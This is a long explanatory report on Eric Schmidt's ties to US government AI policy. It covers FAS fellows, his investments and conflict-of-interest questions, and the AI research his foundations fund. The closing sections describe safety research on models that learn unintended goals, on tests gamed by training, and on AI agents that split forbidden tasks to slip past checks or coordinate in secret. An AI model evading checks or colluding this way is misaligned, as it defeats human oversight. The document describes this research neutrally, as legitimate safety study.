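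The statement's appeal to tradition is historically fair, although a law that welcomes outside help doesn't determine which outsiders are suitable. Its point about the lack of an example is stronger, since the story identified no decision. But the statement doesn't mention Kalil, whose whole role was to advise, or explain Ho's email.

An OSTP spokesperson said that the office works with many outside groups and that its lawyers review any potential ethical conflict, according to Telangana Today. The statement was accurate but omitted that some of those lawyers had objected to the Schmidt arrangements and that one of them was now complaining in public.

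### The December report and the count of fellows

The Tech Transparency Project had counted at least 24 FAS fellows in government by the time Politico returned to the subject on 22 December 2022. FAS's online roster listed 22, and archived copies of the page included two more names that FAS had since removed.

One of them was the General Services Administration fellow who also appeared on Schmidt Futures' staff page. His name was on the roster on 23 March and gone by 29 March, the day after the first Politico story. The Tech Transparency Project suspects that FAS was hiding him, and the timing is suspicious. But the other missing name belonged to a climate specialist at the Energy Department with no known tie to Schmidt, which suggests that FAS also removed people for ordinary reasons, such as the end of a fellowship.

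The group singled out about five of these fellows as having close ties to Schmidt, including the two at OSTP. For most of the others, the only known link was that Schmidt Futures gave money to the fund that supported them.

Politico's second report, "Ex-Google boss helps fund dozens of jobs in Biden's administration", gave a similar total, saying that Schmidt was helping to fund the salaries of more than two dozen officials. The Washington Times (2022) reported that FAS fellows had worked at two White House councils (on economics and the environment), the departments of Energy, Education, Health, Transportation and Homeland Security, and the Federal Trade Commission. At least six were in the Office of Evaluation Sciences, a unit of the General Services Administration that advises other agencies.

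The Washington Times exaggerated the story when it repeated it. It put all of the jobs "in the White House", which its own list contradicts. It also wrote that Schmidt Futures covered the fellows' salaries, when the original claim was that Schmidt helped to fund them. "Dozens" in Politico's headline also made a number a little above 24 sound larger.

The larger count makes the programme look more important, but it weakens the case against Schmidt. Someone trying to steer AI policy would be unlikely to fund people who evaluate government programmes or promote clean energy. The pattern fits better with FAS's own account that it finds experts for whichever agencies ask. The cases of Kalil and the two OSTP employees still need explaining, and the December report added little about them.

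#### The replies

The White House denied that Schmidt had any influence on policy. "Any suggestion otherwise is false," a spokesperson said, adding that the administration had the strictest ethics rules in history. Such a general assurance can't be checked, and the rules had not stopped Kalil from starting work.

Schmidt's spokesperson said that Schmidt had "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements" and that the fellows worked for the public's benefit, not his. The spokesperson agreed it was reasonable to review relations between companies and government, but argued that people with rare expertise should be able to move between them. The disclosure requirements are easy to meet, because the law requires almost no disclosure from someone who funds a nonprofit that lends staff to the government.

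FYI's *What's Ahead*, a science policy bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, reports that FAS relied on internal conflict-of-interest safeguards that in effect separated its donors from its placements. Both FAS and Schmidt Futures also cited the 30% ceiling on any one funder's share, according to InfluenceWatch, but the ceiling does not explain Ho's email.

The firewall's value depends on who runs it, and FAS's chairman, Gilman Louie, had ties to Schmidt. He had served on the NSCAI under Schmidt and was also chief executive of America's Frontier Fund. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site, says that Schmidt supplied more than a quarter of that fund's operating costs. A chairman doesn't normally pick fellows, and Louie had chaired FAS since 2009, long before these events. Still, an outsider would trust the firewall more if he did not run another organisation that depended on the same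 donor.

### Did the complaint or the letters lead to a finding?

Wallace filed a formal whistleblower complaint in March 2022. The Tech Transparency Project says it stemmed from the potential conflicts that Schmidt Futures' role created. No outcome seems to have been published, but such complaints often end without a public report, so this doesn't show whether investigators agreed with her. The White House upheld her earlier complaint, which was about Lander.

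Protect the Public's Trust, a group that campaigns on government ethics, also tried to get the documents. It sent OSTP a request under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 April 2022. *FOIA Request* (2022) asked for every communication since Biden's inauguration between any OSTP employee and more than 20 listed organisations. OSTP replied four days later that this was too broad. The objection was reasonable, because the list included the whole of Harvard and MIT, with which a science office must exchange a huge number of emails. A request for Kalil's and Aidinoff's correspondence with Schmidt Futures would have been much harder to refuse. The group sued on 2 December, and it is unclear whether the suit produced anything useful.

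Republicans in Congress wrote a series of letters, the early ones about Lander. By 10 March, Republicans on the House Oversight Committee had asked twice for reports on misconduct at OSTP. On 26 April, House Republicans wrote to the White House counsel and the head of the Office of Government Ethics about Schmidt. In their notice, they said that Schmidt's "nonprofit foundation" was paying several OSTP employees, but Schmidt Futures was a company, and "several" was probably too high. Members of both chambers coupled their complaints about conflicts of interest with a call for new leadership at the office, according to Research Professional News' *Politicians demand answers over alleged conflicts of interest*. Republicans were the minority in both chambers, so they could not force a reply.

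Grassley's letters of 10 January 2023 were the most careful of these efforts. He wrote to seven agencies and three White House offices that had recently hosted FAS fellows. He asked each to list its assignees and their duties, and to provide each assignee's agreement and its own correspondence with FAS and Schmidt Futures, by 24 January. He also asked OSTP to explain how it checked assignees for conflicts of interest. Grassley sent a parallel letter to the Energy Department, which was sensible because the department's part in paying Aidinoff was unexplained.

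The agreements were the right records to ask for, but Grassley belonged to the minority party in the Senate. For that reason, COSSA, an association of social science societies, doubted at the time that the inquiry would get far, in a newsletter item titled *Sen. Chuck Grassley Seeking Information on Science Fellows*. It seems to have been right, since no report or finding from the inquiry has come to light.

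In the House, by contrast, Republicans took control that same month, and Frank Lucas became chairman of the Science Committee, which oversees OSTP. FYI's report on his plans covered supply chains, space, clean energy, threats from China and the administration's spending, but did not mention Schmidt. The members who had demanded answers now had the power to compel them, but apparently had other priorities. Perhaps they thought there was little left to find. Lucas also shared Schmidt's concern about China, which may have mattered.

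### Legality, appearance and effect

Grassley accepted that the law allows the basic arrangement. No public finding says that Schmidt, FAS or any fellow broke the law.

It is unclear whether Aidinoff had worked at FAS for the 90 days that an IPA assignment requires. Ho's email describes him as about to become an FAS fellow and gives no sign that he had already worked there. OSTP may have brought him in under some other hiring power. It is also unclear whether Kalil stayed out of anything that would directly affect the finances of Schmidt Futures, as he probably had to do as its employee. Nothing published shows that he failed to.

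The appearance of a conflict is well established. OSTP's own lawyers saw the problem in 2021, before any reporter did. The office helps steer AI policy and science funding, Schmidt had large investments in AI companies, and one of his executives, Kalil, was advising the office while on Schmidt's payroll. An ordinary observer could reasonably wonder whose interests Kalil had in mind. He stopped advising the office after complaints, which suggests that someone inside the government shared that concern.

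There is no proof that Schmidt's money changed a decision. Neither the accounts of the Politico reports nor Grassley's letter to OSTP names a policy, grant or appointment that came out differently because of it. The Tech Transparency Project comes closest, listing Day One proposals that resemble Schmidt's own projects. One sought $5 billion a year for ten years for a government technology fund much like America's Frontier Fund. But these are proposals that FAS, a nonprofit, published on its website, not decisions by OSTP.

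Winters argues more broadly that federal policy put AI development ahead of people's rights, and that Schmidt both guided this policy and benefited from it. Most of his evidence concerns the NSCAI, which finished its main report in March 2021, before Lander took office and before the first FAS fellow started. If Schmidt did move American policy in that direction, he did it mainly through a commission that Congress created, and the fellows came too late to matter much. OSTP's agenda does not fit the charge very well either. The White House listed algorithmic accountability among Aidinoff's priorities as chief of staff at about the time that SCSP, by Winters's account, was dismissing protective AI rules as "virtue signaling".

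The lack of an example is only weak evidence in Schmidt's favor, though. Advice in a meeting or a comment on a draft rarely leaves a public trace, and nobody outside the government has seen the records that might contain an example. The most useful records would be those from Kalil's four months. Unlike a count of fellows, his calendar and the drafts he commented on would show whether he worked on anything that affected Schmidt's interests.

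## Did Schmidt stand to gain from the policies he promoted?

Yes, several policies he urged would raise the value of things he owned. The possible gain varies widely between holdings, and nobody has shown that he gave any advice in order to profit from it. Drones are the closest and most recent match between his advice and his holdings. Schmidt has been urging the United States to buy more of them, and a company he founded now sells them to the Pentagon.

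### What he owned

There is no complete public list of Schmidt's investments during his years as a government adviser, so the evidence comes from several partial sources. Winters listed holdings in his analysis for EPIC. Warren (2022), a Democratic senator, collected press findings in a letter to the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. The Tech Transparency Project went through tax filings, company records and emails. It regularly criticises large technology firms, including Google, and its parent is a watchdog group, according to Campaign for Accountability's *Eric Schmidt’s Hidden Influence Over US Defense Spending* (2022). The documents it finds are useful, but it tends to interpret them in the way least favourable to Schmidt.

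The total is large. Warren cites a finding by the news site Protocol that Schmidt and his business partners had put more than $2 billion into companies focused on AI. PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy* passes on a count of at least 57 AI companies backed by funds that he runs or has a stake in. These are the holdings that matter most for the question of conflict:

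| Holding | When | Policy he urged | How direct is the link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, millions of shares | Throughout | More federal use of AI; military radio spectrum for 5G | Real, but small for a company of this size |
| Rebellion Defense, military AI software | While he chaired the NSCAI | Military adoption of AI | Close |
| Duality Technologies, a DARPA contractor | While he chaired the NSCAI | More defence research on AI | Fairly close |
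| Beacon, AI for freight | While he chaired the NSCAI | General support for AI | Weak |
| Abacus.AI, machine learning for businesses | By 2022 | General support for AI | Weak |
| SandboxAQ, AI and quantum technology | From 2022 | SCSP's work on quantum technology | Fairly close, but after the NSCAI |
| Chip makers, including Nvidia, Micron and NXP | By 2023 | Subsidies for chip factories; export controls | Close for subsidies; controls cut the other way |
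| Perennial Autonomy, drones | By 2026 | Large purchases of drones | Very close |

Rebellion Defense is the strongest case from the NSCAI years. Schmidt and his venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, were early investors. The Air Force chose Rebellion to compete for work on a battlefield data system, with contracts worth up to $950 million, though it didn't have to order anything close to that amount. Still, the company's whole business was selling AI to the military, and the commission's central advice was that the military should buy a lot more of it.

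The link to Alphabet is older. Warren's letter cites a 2019 ProPublica report that Google won a $17 million Pentagon subcontract for image recognition a year after Schmidt's seat on the Defense Innovation Board let him see how the department used such services. ProPublica also reported that he had "carte blanche" to travel around the department, and that a board employee, Roma Laster, had raised concerns about how close he was to it. The money was trivial for Google. Schmidt's access is the better ground for complaint, since other companies bidding for Pentagon work had no former chief executive with that access.

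As an investor in dozens of AI companies, Schmidt also stood to gain if the government held off on regulating AI, which would help almost everything in the table. In a May 2023 television interview that Fortune (2023) covered, he opposed "premature regulation" and said he would prefer an agreement among the main companies. In December 2021, he had suggested waiting "until something bad happens" before working out how to regulate, because China wasn't slowing down. But plenty of people with no AI shares held the same view in 2023, so his investments aren't needed to explain it.

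Some holdings on critics' lists don't match any particular policy. Winters, for example, includes a 20% stake in D.E. Shaw, a $60 billion hedge fund that could make or lose money under almost any AI policy.

### CNBC's investigation and the disclosure rules

On 24 October 2022 Eamon Javers of CNBC reported that Schmidt had helped write AI laws without publicly disclosing his investments in AI start-ups. One example was Beacon, in which Schmidt had invested personally, but he had declared that stake to the government. CNBC added a public connection between the investment and his work on the boards.

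Schmidt was a special government employee, the legal category for part-time advisers. According to Warren, the Pentagon requires these advisers to report their finances to the department, rather than publicly, and to sign a statement promising to stay out of any "particular matter" that could affect what they have reported. An adviser who breaks the criminal law on conflicts of interest risks up to five years in prison, or a civil penalty of up to $110,107 for each breach.

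The disclosure requirements did not give the public a right to see Schmidt's form. It ran to 38 pages, far more than any other commissioner's, and the government withheld all of it from a public-records request, according to Winters. So Schmidt could have met the requirements, as his spokesperson said, without the public knowing what he owned, as CNBC said.

The phrase "particular matter" leaves a bigger gap. Federal ethics rules apply it to decisions about specific parties or a narrow, identifiable group, such as the award of a contract or a rule for one industry. They exclude broad policy that affects a large and varied group. Advice to hire Rebellion would fall under the ban, but no published evidence suggests that Schmidt gave any. Advice to double AI research spending probably falls outside it, because the increase would affect universities, laboratories and thousands of companies. The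 law therefore does little about an adviser who argues, sincerely or not, for a bigger market in which his companies will compete.

The withheld form should show whether Schmidt declared Innovation Endeavors' stakes in defence contractors individually or declared only the fund. If he declared only the fund, an ethics official might never have noticed the stakes in Rebellion or Duality.

### Warren's inquiry

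Warren sent her letter on 13 December 2022, seven weeks after CNBC's report. She asked ten questions and wanted answers by 17 January. The useful ones were about specific records:

- Had the Pentagon given Schmidt, or any other member of the two boards, a waiver from the ethics rules?
- Had it asked anyone to sell investments?
- Did it know what Innovation Endeavors owned?
- Did it know about Beacon while Schmidt chaired the commission, and if so, did it tell him to sell or step aside?

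It is unclear whether the Pentagon ever answered. A waiver would have shown that the agency granting it had found a conflict of interest and judged it tolerable.

Senator Elizabeth Warren called the conflict of interest "clear", but the summary in her office's *Senator Warren Questions DoD on Former Google CEO’s Conflicts of Interest* (2022) says that contracts for companies in which Schmidt had invested "may have" created a direct conflict. The evidence better supports the second wording. Warren showed that he held the investments, that some of the companies won federal contracts and that he had called for more spending on AI, but not that he had any part in awarding a contract. She also pointed to $75 million that the Senate's defence bill added to carry out the commission's recommendations, but did not indicate that any of it was meant for one of his companies.

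Still, she proposed a sensible remedy in her Anti-Corruption and Public Integrity Act, which would make agencies publish ethics and recusal information for advisory committee members. If it had been law in 2018, readers could have checked the commission's advice against its chairman's recusals.

### Chips and America's Frontier Fund

The commission wanted large public subsidies for chip factories, and in July 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $52 billion for the industry and a 25% tax credit. Schmidt had campaigned for the bill. That month he called it "vital" in a letter to The Wall Street Journal that did not mention his own financial interest, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act*.

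Schmidt's interest in the bill was smaller than a list of his chip holdings suggests. The shares in Nvidia, Micron, NXP, On Semiconductor and Taiwan's TSMC belonged to the Schmidt Family Foundation, a charity whose gains can't go back to the Schmidts. His private stakes were more modest. Tomorrow Ventures, another of his investment firms, held nearly a million shares in the chip maker Navitas, and Steel Perlot, an investment company he chaired, joined a $4 million funding round for a chip start-up weeks after the act became law. He should have told the Journal's readers about these stakes, but anyone with a large portfolio of technology shares would have had a similar interest in the bill.

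America's Frontier Fund raises a harder question, because its founders wanted it to invest government money alongside private money. The NSCAI had recommended an investment consortium modelled on In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in start-ups for the CIA. Six months later, Jordan Blashek of Schmidt Futures incorporated the Frontier Fund on much the same model. Gilman Louie, who had been a commissioner under Schmidt and the first head of In-Q-Tel, came to run it. According to Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt’s Hidden Influence Over US Defense Spending*, a draft press release briefly posted on the fund's website in May 2022 listed Schmidt among its "Board of Directors and anchor funders". The site's board list at the time left him out but included Eric Braverman, the chief executive of Schmidt Futures.

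The fund chose to focus first on chips, AI and advanced networks, and Schmidt had money in all of them. If he had influence over the fund, public money could go to companies he already owned, or the fund's approval could raise their value. There is a precedent, since The Wall Street Journal found in 2016 that nearly half of In-Q-Tel's trustees had financial ties to companies it had backed. But the Tech Transparency Project described only what the fund's structure would allow, and didn't name any company owned by Schmidt that had received money from the fund.

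The founders also sought support in an awkward way. In July 2021 Schmidt Futures invited Eric Lander, then head of OSTP, to a retreat at a private Montana resort and offered his family seats on a chartered jet. The same weekend, one of his advisers, who had worked for the NSCAI, discussed the planned fund with Louie. Lander's spokesperson said he had repaid the applicable expenses and White House lawyers had approved the trip. The fund said none of its employees attended the retreat. After leaving government, Lander joined the executive board of Steel Perlot.

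Schmidt reportedly wanted the government to put $1 billion into the fund. In 2023, the fund told the Tech Transparency Project that it had not applied for or received CHIPS Act money and had not lobbied for the act. It had, however, paid a law firm at least $140,000 for lobbying in 2022. By the time of the fund's statement, New Mexico's state investment council had committed $100 million to a vehicle the fund managed.

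Federal support came later, through a Pentagon programme that finances venture capital funds. *The Pentagon is committing $150M to a maritime-tech VC fund* (Mathews, 2026) reports that America's Frontier Fund was added to the programme in early 2025. Another fund in the programme got a loan of up to $150 million, with no repayments for ten years, on condition that it raised $120 million privately. The Frontier Fund's terms are not public. CyberScoop's *White House backed fund promises to accelerate ‘deep tech’ advancements in cybersecurity* names Peter Thiel and Craig Newmark as backers alongside Schmidt. Comparing the fund's investments with Schmidt's own would mostly settle whether he stood to gain.

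### Investments in China

In April 2024 the Tech Transparency Project accused Schmidt, in *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, of warning about China's AI industry while investing in it. Its main finding, drawn from a tax return, is that in 2019, when Schmidt was chairing the NSCAI, the Schmidt Fund put almost $17 million into a vehicle that feeds money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity group. Hillhouse had invested in Alibaba and Baidu, and had led a funding round for Yitu, whose facial recognition technology China's police use. The NSCAI's final report called Hillhouse a "$60 billion behemoth" when describing the competition Western investors faced. Bloomberg had already reported that another Schmidt foundation held shares in Alibaba and Tencent.

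The Chinese holdings are embarrassing, but they count against the accusation that Schmidt promoted rivalry for profit. Tension between the United States and China tends to hurt Chinese technology shares, so his foundations stood to lose from the policies he was recommending. The family foundation also held a stake in Nvidia, which sells fewer chips when export controls tighten. The $17 million Hillhouse stake equalled about 1.6% of the Schmidt Fund's assets at the end of 2020, too little to be the hedge that a more cynical reader might suspect. It looks much more like an ordinary choice by whoever managed the endowment.

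Returns on a stake of that size could cover only a tiny fraction of what the Schmidt Fund spends, so the group's suggestion that Chinese AI companies may be indirectly funding SCSP is also weak.

The emails that the group obtained are more serious than the shares. In September 2019 a Schmidt Futures employee asked an NSCAI research director about people Schmidt might meet "in a personal capacity" on a trip to China that November. The director was "happy to help out", and the employee then handed out tasks, including a page on interesting companies in Beijing. Special government employees may not have subordinates do personal work on official time. The government blacked out the names of the people who got the tasks, so it is uncertain how much work anyone at the commission did. If the commission's staff did them, that would be a small breach, but a clearer one than anything in the argument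 about his portfolio.

On the trip, Schmidt had dinner with Kai-Fu Lee, who invests in Chinese AI companies, and spoke with Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister. According to a Chinese summary, he told Fu that the United States should treat China as a competitor, not an enemy. That was milder than his language in Washington at the time.

### Schmidt's defence

In 2023 Schmidt's spokesperson repeated to the Tech Transparency Project that Schmidt had met every disclosure requirement. The spokesperson added that he had "volunteered his time" on government committees under both parties and was one of many executives trying to fix the country's weaknesses in technology. His supporters can add that the government needs advisers who know the industry, and such people nearly always own part of it. Knight (2023), in *Eric Schmidt Is Building the Perfect AI War-Fighting Machine*, grants that Schmidt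 may be uniquely well placed to understand what the Pentagon needs, but notes that his industry ties raise questions.

The case that Schmidt wasn't motivated by profit is fairly strong. He was rich before he advised anyone, and he gives away far more than he could plausibly earn from a stake in a company like Beacon. He also supported export controls, which don't obviously help his portfolio. He was already urging the Pentagon to adopt AI years before he had a drone company, which suggests that he invests in what he already believes in.

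An adviser can be sincere and still have a conflict of interest. Someone who believes that AI will decide the next war will invest in AI companies and tell the government to invest in AI too. His investments then give him a reason to overlook evidence that he is wrong. Conflict-of-interest rules are based on what officials own because nobody can verify their motives.

The argument about expertise justifies appointing people with investments, but it doesn't justify keeping those investments secret or making the person who holds them chairman. The government could have put Schmidt on the commission, published his holdings and let someone else lead the work on military purchasing. He also can't easily say that the commission's advice was too general to affect anyone's finances, since he boasted that it had helped get one bill "modified by $200 billion".

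### Rockets, energy and drones

Schmidt's business interests have moved closer to SCSP's subjects since 2025. He runs the rocket maker Relativity Space, and SCSP has published a study of China's commercial space industry. The link is loose, because studying Chinese competitors is different from asking the government to buy American rockets, and Relativity would be one of several companies to benefit if it did buy more. In energy, the Tech Transparency Project has identified his stakes in the battery maker Amprius and two smaller companies, WattBuy and PowerGen. SCSP has written about fusion and has asked for cheap public loans for large AI projects. Such loans could help anyone who builds or powers data centres, though none of those three companies is an obvious candidate for them.

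Drones are a different case because Schmidt founded Perennial Autonomy, previously called Swift Beat, which The Insider's *General AI* (2026) describes as one of the main companies bringing AI to the Ukrainian front. In 2026 it also became a substantial supplier to the Pentagon. It won a three-year contract that lets the government order up to $500 million of counter-drone systems as it goes, according to UAS Magazine's *Perennial Autonomy awarded $500 million IDIQ contract to deliver counter-drone systems*. Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*, reports that the Pentagon ordered 8,000 attack drones from Perennial in the autumn. The Army has also made Merops, a low-cost interceptor drone that is probably Perennial's, a permanent programme, which took 142 days according to Newdick (2026), in *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program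 Of Record*.

SCSP has made recommendations in this field. Its defence director, James Ryseff, called for "scalable fleets of drones and autonomous systems" when explaining *Offset-X Evolved* to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Schmidt had given similar advice in *Superintelligence Strategy*. He repeated it at SCSP's exposition in May 2026, and news of the $500 million contract came within two weeks.

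The speech can't have produced the contract, which must have taken much longer than that to negotiate. There is also good evidence that Perennial earned its drone order. The Pentagon bases the size of these orders on scores in field tests, and Perennial came first in the long-range category. A competitor, Neros, won a bigger order, for 14,000 drones.

Even so, this is the most direct link between Schmidt's advice and his own business, because the advice now concerns a specific type of weapon that his company makes rather than AI in general. The competition agenda also shapes the market in the company's favour. The Pentagon barred Chinese-made parts from drones in a contest for $300 million in contracts, and most of the start-ups failed to meet that condition, according to The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family*. The ban has sound military reasons, but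 it also removes rivals that rely on cheap Chinese components.

The rules that applied to Schmidt at the NSCAI don't cover this, because chairing a private think tank is not a government job. Tax law forbids a private foundation from using its money for its founder's benefit, but it allows incidental benefits, and any benefit from advice to buy drones from whoever makes the best ones would probably count as incidental. That leaves disclosure, which is voluntary and costs nothing. In September 2026, the Ukrainian news site LB.ua presented Schmidt's views on the war in *Перемогти Росію тепер означає більше ніж передавати зброю* (2026) and noted in its summary that he was involved in developing drones used in Ukraine. SCSP could put a similar line at the front of anything it publishes on drones.

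## What AI research does the Schmidt money pay for?

Schmidt also funds a good deal of university research on AI, mostly through Schmidt Sciences. The money supports professors who study how to make AI safer, young scientists who use AI in other fields, and some work on AI's social effects. Little of this resembles SCSP's work. Schmidt Sciences opened its 2026 calls for safety research to applicants in any country, and competition with China was not among the aims.

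### AI2050

Schmidt Futures launched AI2050, a fellowship programme for AI researchers, in February 2022 with five senior fellows (Schmidt Futures 2022). The Schmidts committed $125 million to it over five years. Eric Schmidt chairs it with James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. They ask researchers to imagine that it is 2050 and AI has been hugely beneficial, and then to work on whatever people must have got right for that to happen.

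The topics come from a list of ten "hard problems" that Manyika (2023), in *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, compiled from earlier research and conversations with experts. In shortened form, they are:

1. Overcome the scientific limits of current AI, such as weak causal reasoning, on the way to AGI.
2. Fix known faults, including bias, false statements and poor security.
3. Keep increasingly capable AI under human control, including systems that improve themselves.
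4. Use AI on great challenges such as disease and climate change.
5. Deal with AI's effects on jobs, ownership and competition.
6. Give countries and people who aren't building AI a share in it.
7. Develop and deploy AI responsibly across different fields and cultures.
8. Manage risk, competition and cooperation between countries and companies.
9. Adapt governments, schools and other institutions.
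10. Work out what it means to be human if people no longer need to work.

"Solving" a problem on the list can mean just making enough progress to stay ahead of it. The list is so broad that almost any serious AI project fits somewhere, so it is better read as a statement of interests than as a research plan. It covers making AI both more capable and safer. These aims can conflict, because a breakthrough on the first problem could make the third harder.

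#### How fellows are chosen

Schmidt Sciences chooses fellows through a closed nominations process, so nobody can apply. Its staff then review the candidates. Schmidt Sciences' job advertisement *Associate, AI2050* lists managing the selection and helping with "internal assessment" among the duties. Senior fellows qualify through their existing contributions to the field, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Schmidt Sciences to Award $12 Million to Advance Research on Beneficial AI*.

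Closed nominations save scientists from writing applications that mostly fail, but they favour people the nominators already know. The 2026 cohort has 28 fellows. Moore and Halpern's *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows* lists five at MIT. Three more are at Carnegie Mellon. Another three work in the German city of Tübingen, according to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. These three places have 11 of the 28 fellowships, but this is only weak evidence of favouritism, because all three have strong AI groups that would do well in an open contest too.

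#### What the fellows receive

| Cohort | Fellows | Announced awards |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Early-career fellows only | Up to $5.5 million |
| 2024 | 25 | Up to $12 million |
| 2025 | 28 | More than $18 million |
| 2026 | 28 | Up to $16 million |

The 2026 awards last three years, according to *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* (Kohlhaas, 2026), and average at most about $570,000 per fellow, or $190,000 a year. The 2024 awards lasted two years (Schmidt Sciences, 2024), which works out at up to $240,000 a year each, so the newer fellows probably get less per year.

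The awards in the table add up to about $52 million, less than half of the $125 million the Schmidts promised. The table leaves out the whole 2022 cohort, the 2023 senior fellows, and extra money that fellows can get for computing and joint projects, so the gap doesn't show that the Schmidts have fallen short. But it does make the $125 million a poor guide to what fellows receive.

### The safety grants

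In February 2025 Schmidt Sciences started a separate programme, AI Safety Science, which gave $10 million to 27 projects, an average of $370,000 each (Schmidt Sciences, *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025). The projects were to develop ways to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots, so that the models would be less likely to cause harm, make mistakes or be misused. The Center for AI Safety offered computing power. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Schmidt in March 2025.

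The grantees disagree about how dangerous AI is. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has warned for years that it could cause a catastrophe, while Arvind Narayanan of Princeton co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for the technology. A funder who wanted one particular answer would probably not have chosen both. Another grantee, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, sits on the board of OpenAI, which also gave the researchers access to its models. The access is useful and costs OpenAI little, but safety testing is less independent when it relies on a company that could withdraw its help.

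Schmidt Sciences followed with a call for much larger projects, Science of Trustworthy AI, which closed on 17 May 2026. Applicants could ask for up to $1 million, or for $1 million to $5 million and sometimes more, over one to three years. A single large grant could therefore equal half of the 2025 programme. The research agenda had three aims:

- **Explain why models go wrong.** A model can pass its developer's tests after learning a goal slightly different from the intended one. The difference may appear only in unfamiliar situations, under pressure or in a long exchange.
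- **Measure and correct the problem.** Many tests do a poor job of predicting how a model will behave in use. Anyone proposing a new test had to argue that its scores would mean something, even after developers started training their models to do well on it. Schmidt Sciences also wanted methods that change what a model learns as well as what it says.
- **Oversee systems that outperform people.** If an AI system's work is too difficult for a person to check, developers need some indirect way of telling whether it is correct and safe. This aim also covers groups of AI systems that interact.

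Schmidt Sciences planned to tell applicants its decisions in the summer, but it is unclear how much it has awarded.

Schmidt Sciences also backs the Alignment Project, an international fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute started in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The fund has since grown to £27 million and made its first 60 grants. Other backers include Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and Schmidt's share is unclear. Kolter and Bengio, who have both received safety money from Schmidt Sciences, sit on the project's advisory board. This probably reflects how small the field is, but it means a few people are involved in several of its main sources of money.

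### The fund for multi-agent safety

On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation (a charity) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, a British government agency) announced a joint fund of up to $10 million. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supported the fund. In *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), Google DeepMind invited researchers worldwide to study what happens when millions of AI agents from different organisations interact. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as negotiating a price.

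A group of AI agents can be dangerous even if each of them is safe. For example, even if a developer checks every task that an agent receives, someone could get a forbidden task past the checks by splitting it into harmless-looking pieces and giving each piece to a different agent. Agents could also collude on prices, or one agent's mistake could spread through thousands of others.

Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* divides the research into four areas, and the first is meant to supply the other three with somewhere to run their experiments:

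1. **Testbeds.** Researchers build simulated markets or workplaces in which agents use realistic tools, memories and budgets for long periods. They also have to work out when a result from the simulation would hold outside it.
2. **The science of agent networks.** They look for abilities or goals that a group has and its members don't, and for the points at which a stable network becomes volatile.
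3. **Infrastructure.** They test the systems that agents use to prove their identity, build a reputation and make binding commitments. Human systems don't transfer easily, because an agent can be copied, altered or deleted.
4. **Oversight and control.** They develop ways to detect secret coordination, trace a failure to the agent that caused it, and slow or stop a network.

The call excludes work aimed mainly at making agents more capable, "toy" experiments with simple games, purely philosophical or policy work, and technical remedies for the concentration of power among those who own the best agents. The funders treat concentration of power as a separate agenda, which is defensible in a technical programme, but research on it could also be uncomfortable for Google.

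The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* lists two sizes of grant, up to $300,000 and between $300,000 and $1 million, for one or two years. The fund could pay for ten of the largest projects, or about 33 at $300,000. Schmidt Sciences runs the call, so it has more responsibility than an ordinary co-funder, but the announcements don't state how much of the $10 million it is providing. Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders planned to announce the winners in the autumn.

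The three papers that the funders name as inspirations came from the funders themselves, one each from DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. The papers are reasonable starting points, but researchers who think these funders have misunderstood the problem may struggle to win a grant.

### AI for other sciences

Schmidt Futures announced a $148 million postdoctoral programme in October 2022, more than the total committed to AI2050. The programme places young scientists at nine universities and trains them to use AI in their own fields. Cornell, Chicago, Michigan and the University of California, San Diego are the four American universities. The others are Oxford, Imperial College London, Toronto and two universities in Singapore.

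The University of Toronto took on 11 researchers in 2026 as its third cohort, according to its *Meet U of T’s newest cohort of Schmidt AI in Science Postdoctoral*. Four members of the second cohort won a Schmidt Sciences grant to hold a workshop on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks.

Of the programmes described here, this one probably comes closest to what the NSCAI hoped for, which was to bring AI into science outside the big companies. Its aim is more modest than the safety grants' because the fellows mostly apply AI to existing scientific questions.

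### What a fellowship buys

Francis Bach, a mathematician and computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, is using his 2026 senior fellowship to build a system that audits AI agents from outside. It will compare what an agent does, in normal use and in controlled tests, with safety limits that people wrote down in advance. It will give each action one of three verdicts: the evidence supports it, the agent needs more information, or the agent should leave the decision to someone else. Because the system relies on behaviour, it could be useful even when a company keeps its model secret. But it can enforce only the limits that someone thought to write down.

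Andrea Bajcsy of Carnegie Mellon plans to develop methods for steering the newest general-purpose robots while they work, so that they predict the consequences of an action before taking it and ask for help when unsure. These robots run on models trained on huge datasets that outsiders can't inspect, and they can behave unpredictably outside the laboratory.

Melanie Weber of Harvard, a 2025 fellow, wants to build AI models for science that incorporate the geometric structure the laws of physics impose on many problems. An ordinary model has to learn this structure from a large number of examples. Weber's models would consider only physically plausible answers, and so need less data and computing power, according to the Kempner Institute's *Schmidt Sciences Awards Early Career Fellowships to Michael Albergo, Melanie Weber* (2025). To show that the approach works, such a model would have to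 match a much larger general one on real problems.

Bach and Bajcsy won their fellowships only in October 2026, so it is too early to judge their results. The older grants are hard to assess as a group. Stuart Feldman, the president of Schmidt Sciences, describes its *2025 Impact Report* in the preface as a snapshot and not "a comprehensive accounting". Readers can't tell from a collection of success stories how many projects failed or would have gone ahead without Schmidt's money. However, AI2050 publishes the work it supports, so other scientists can at least judge it paper by paper.

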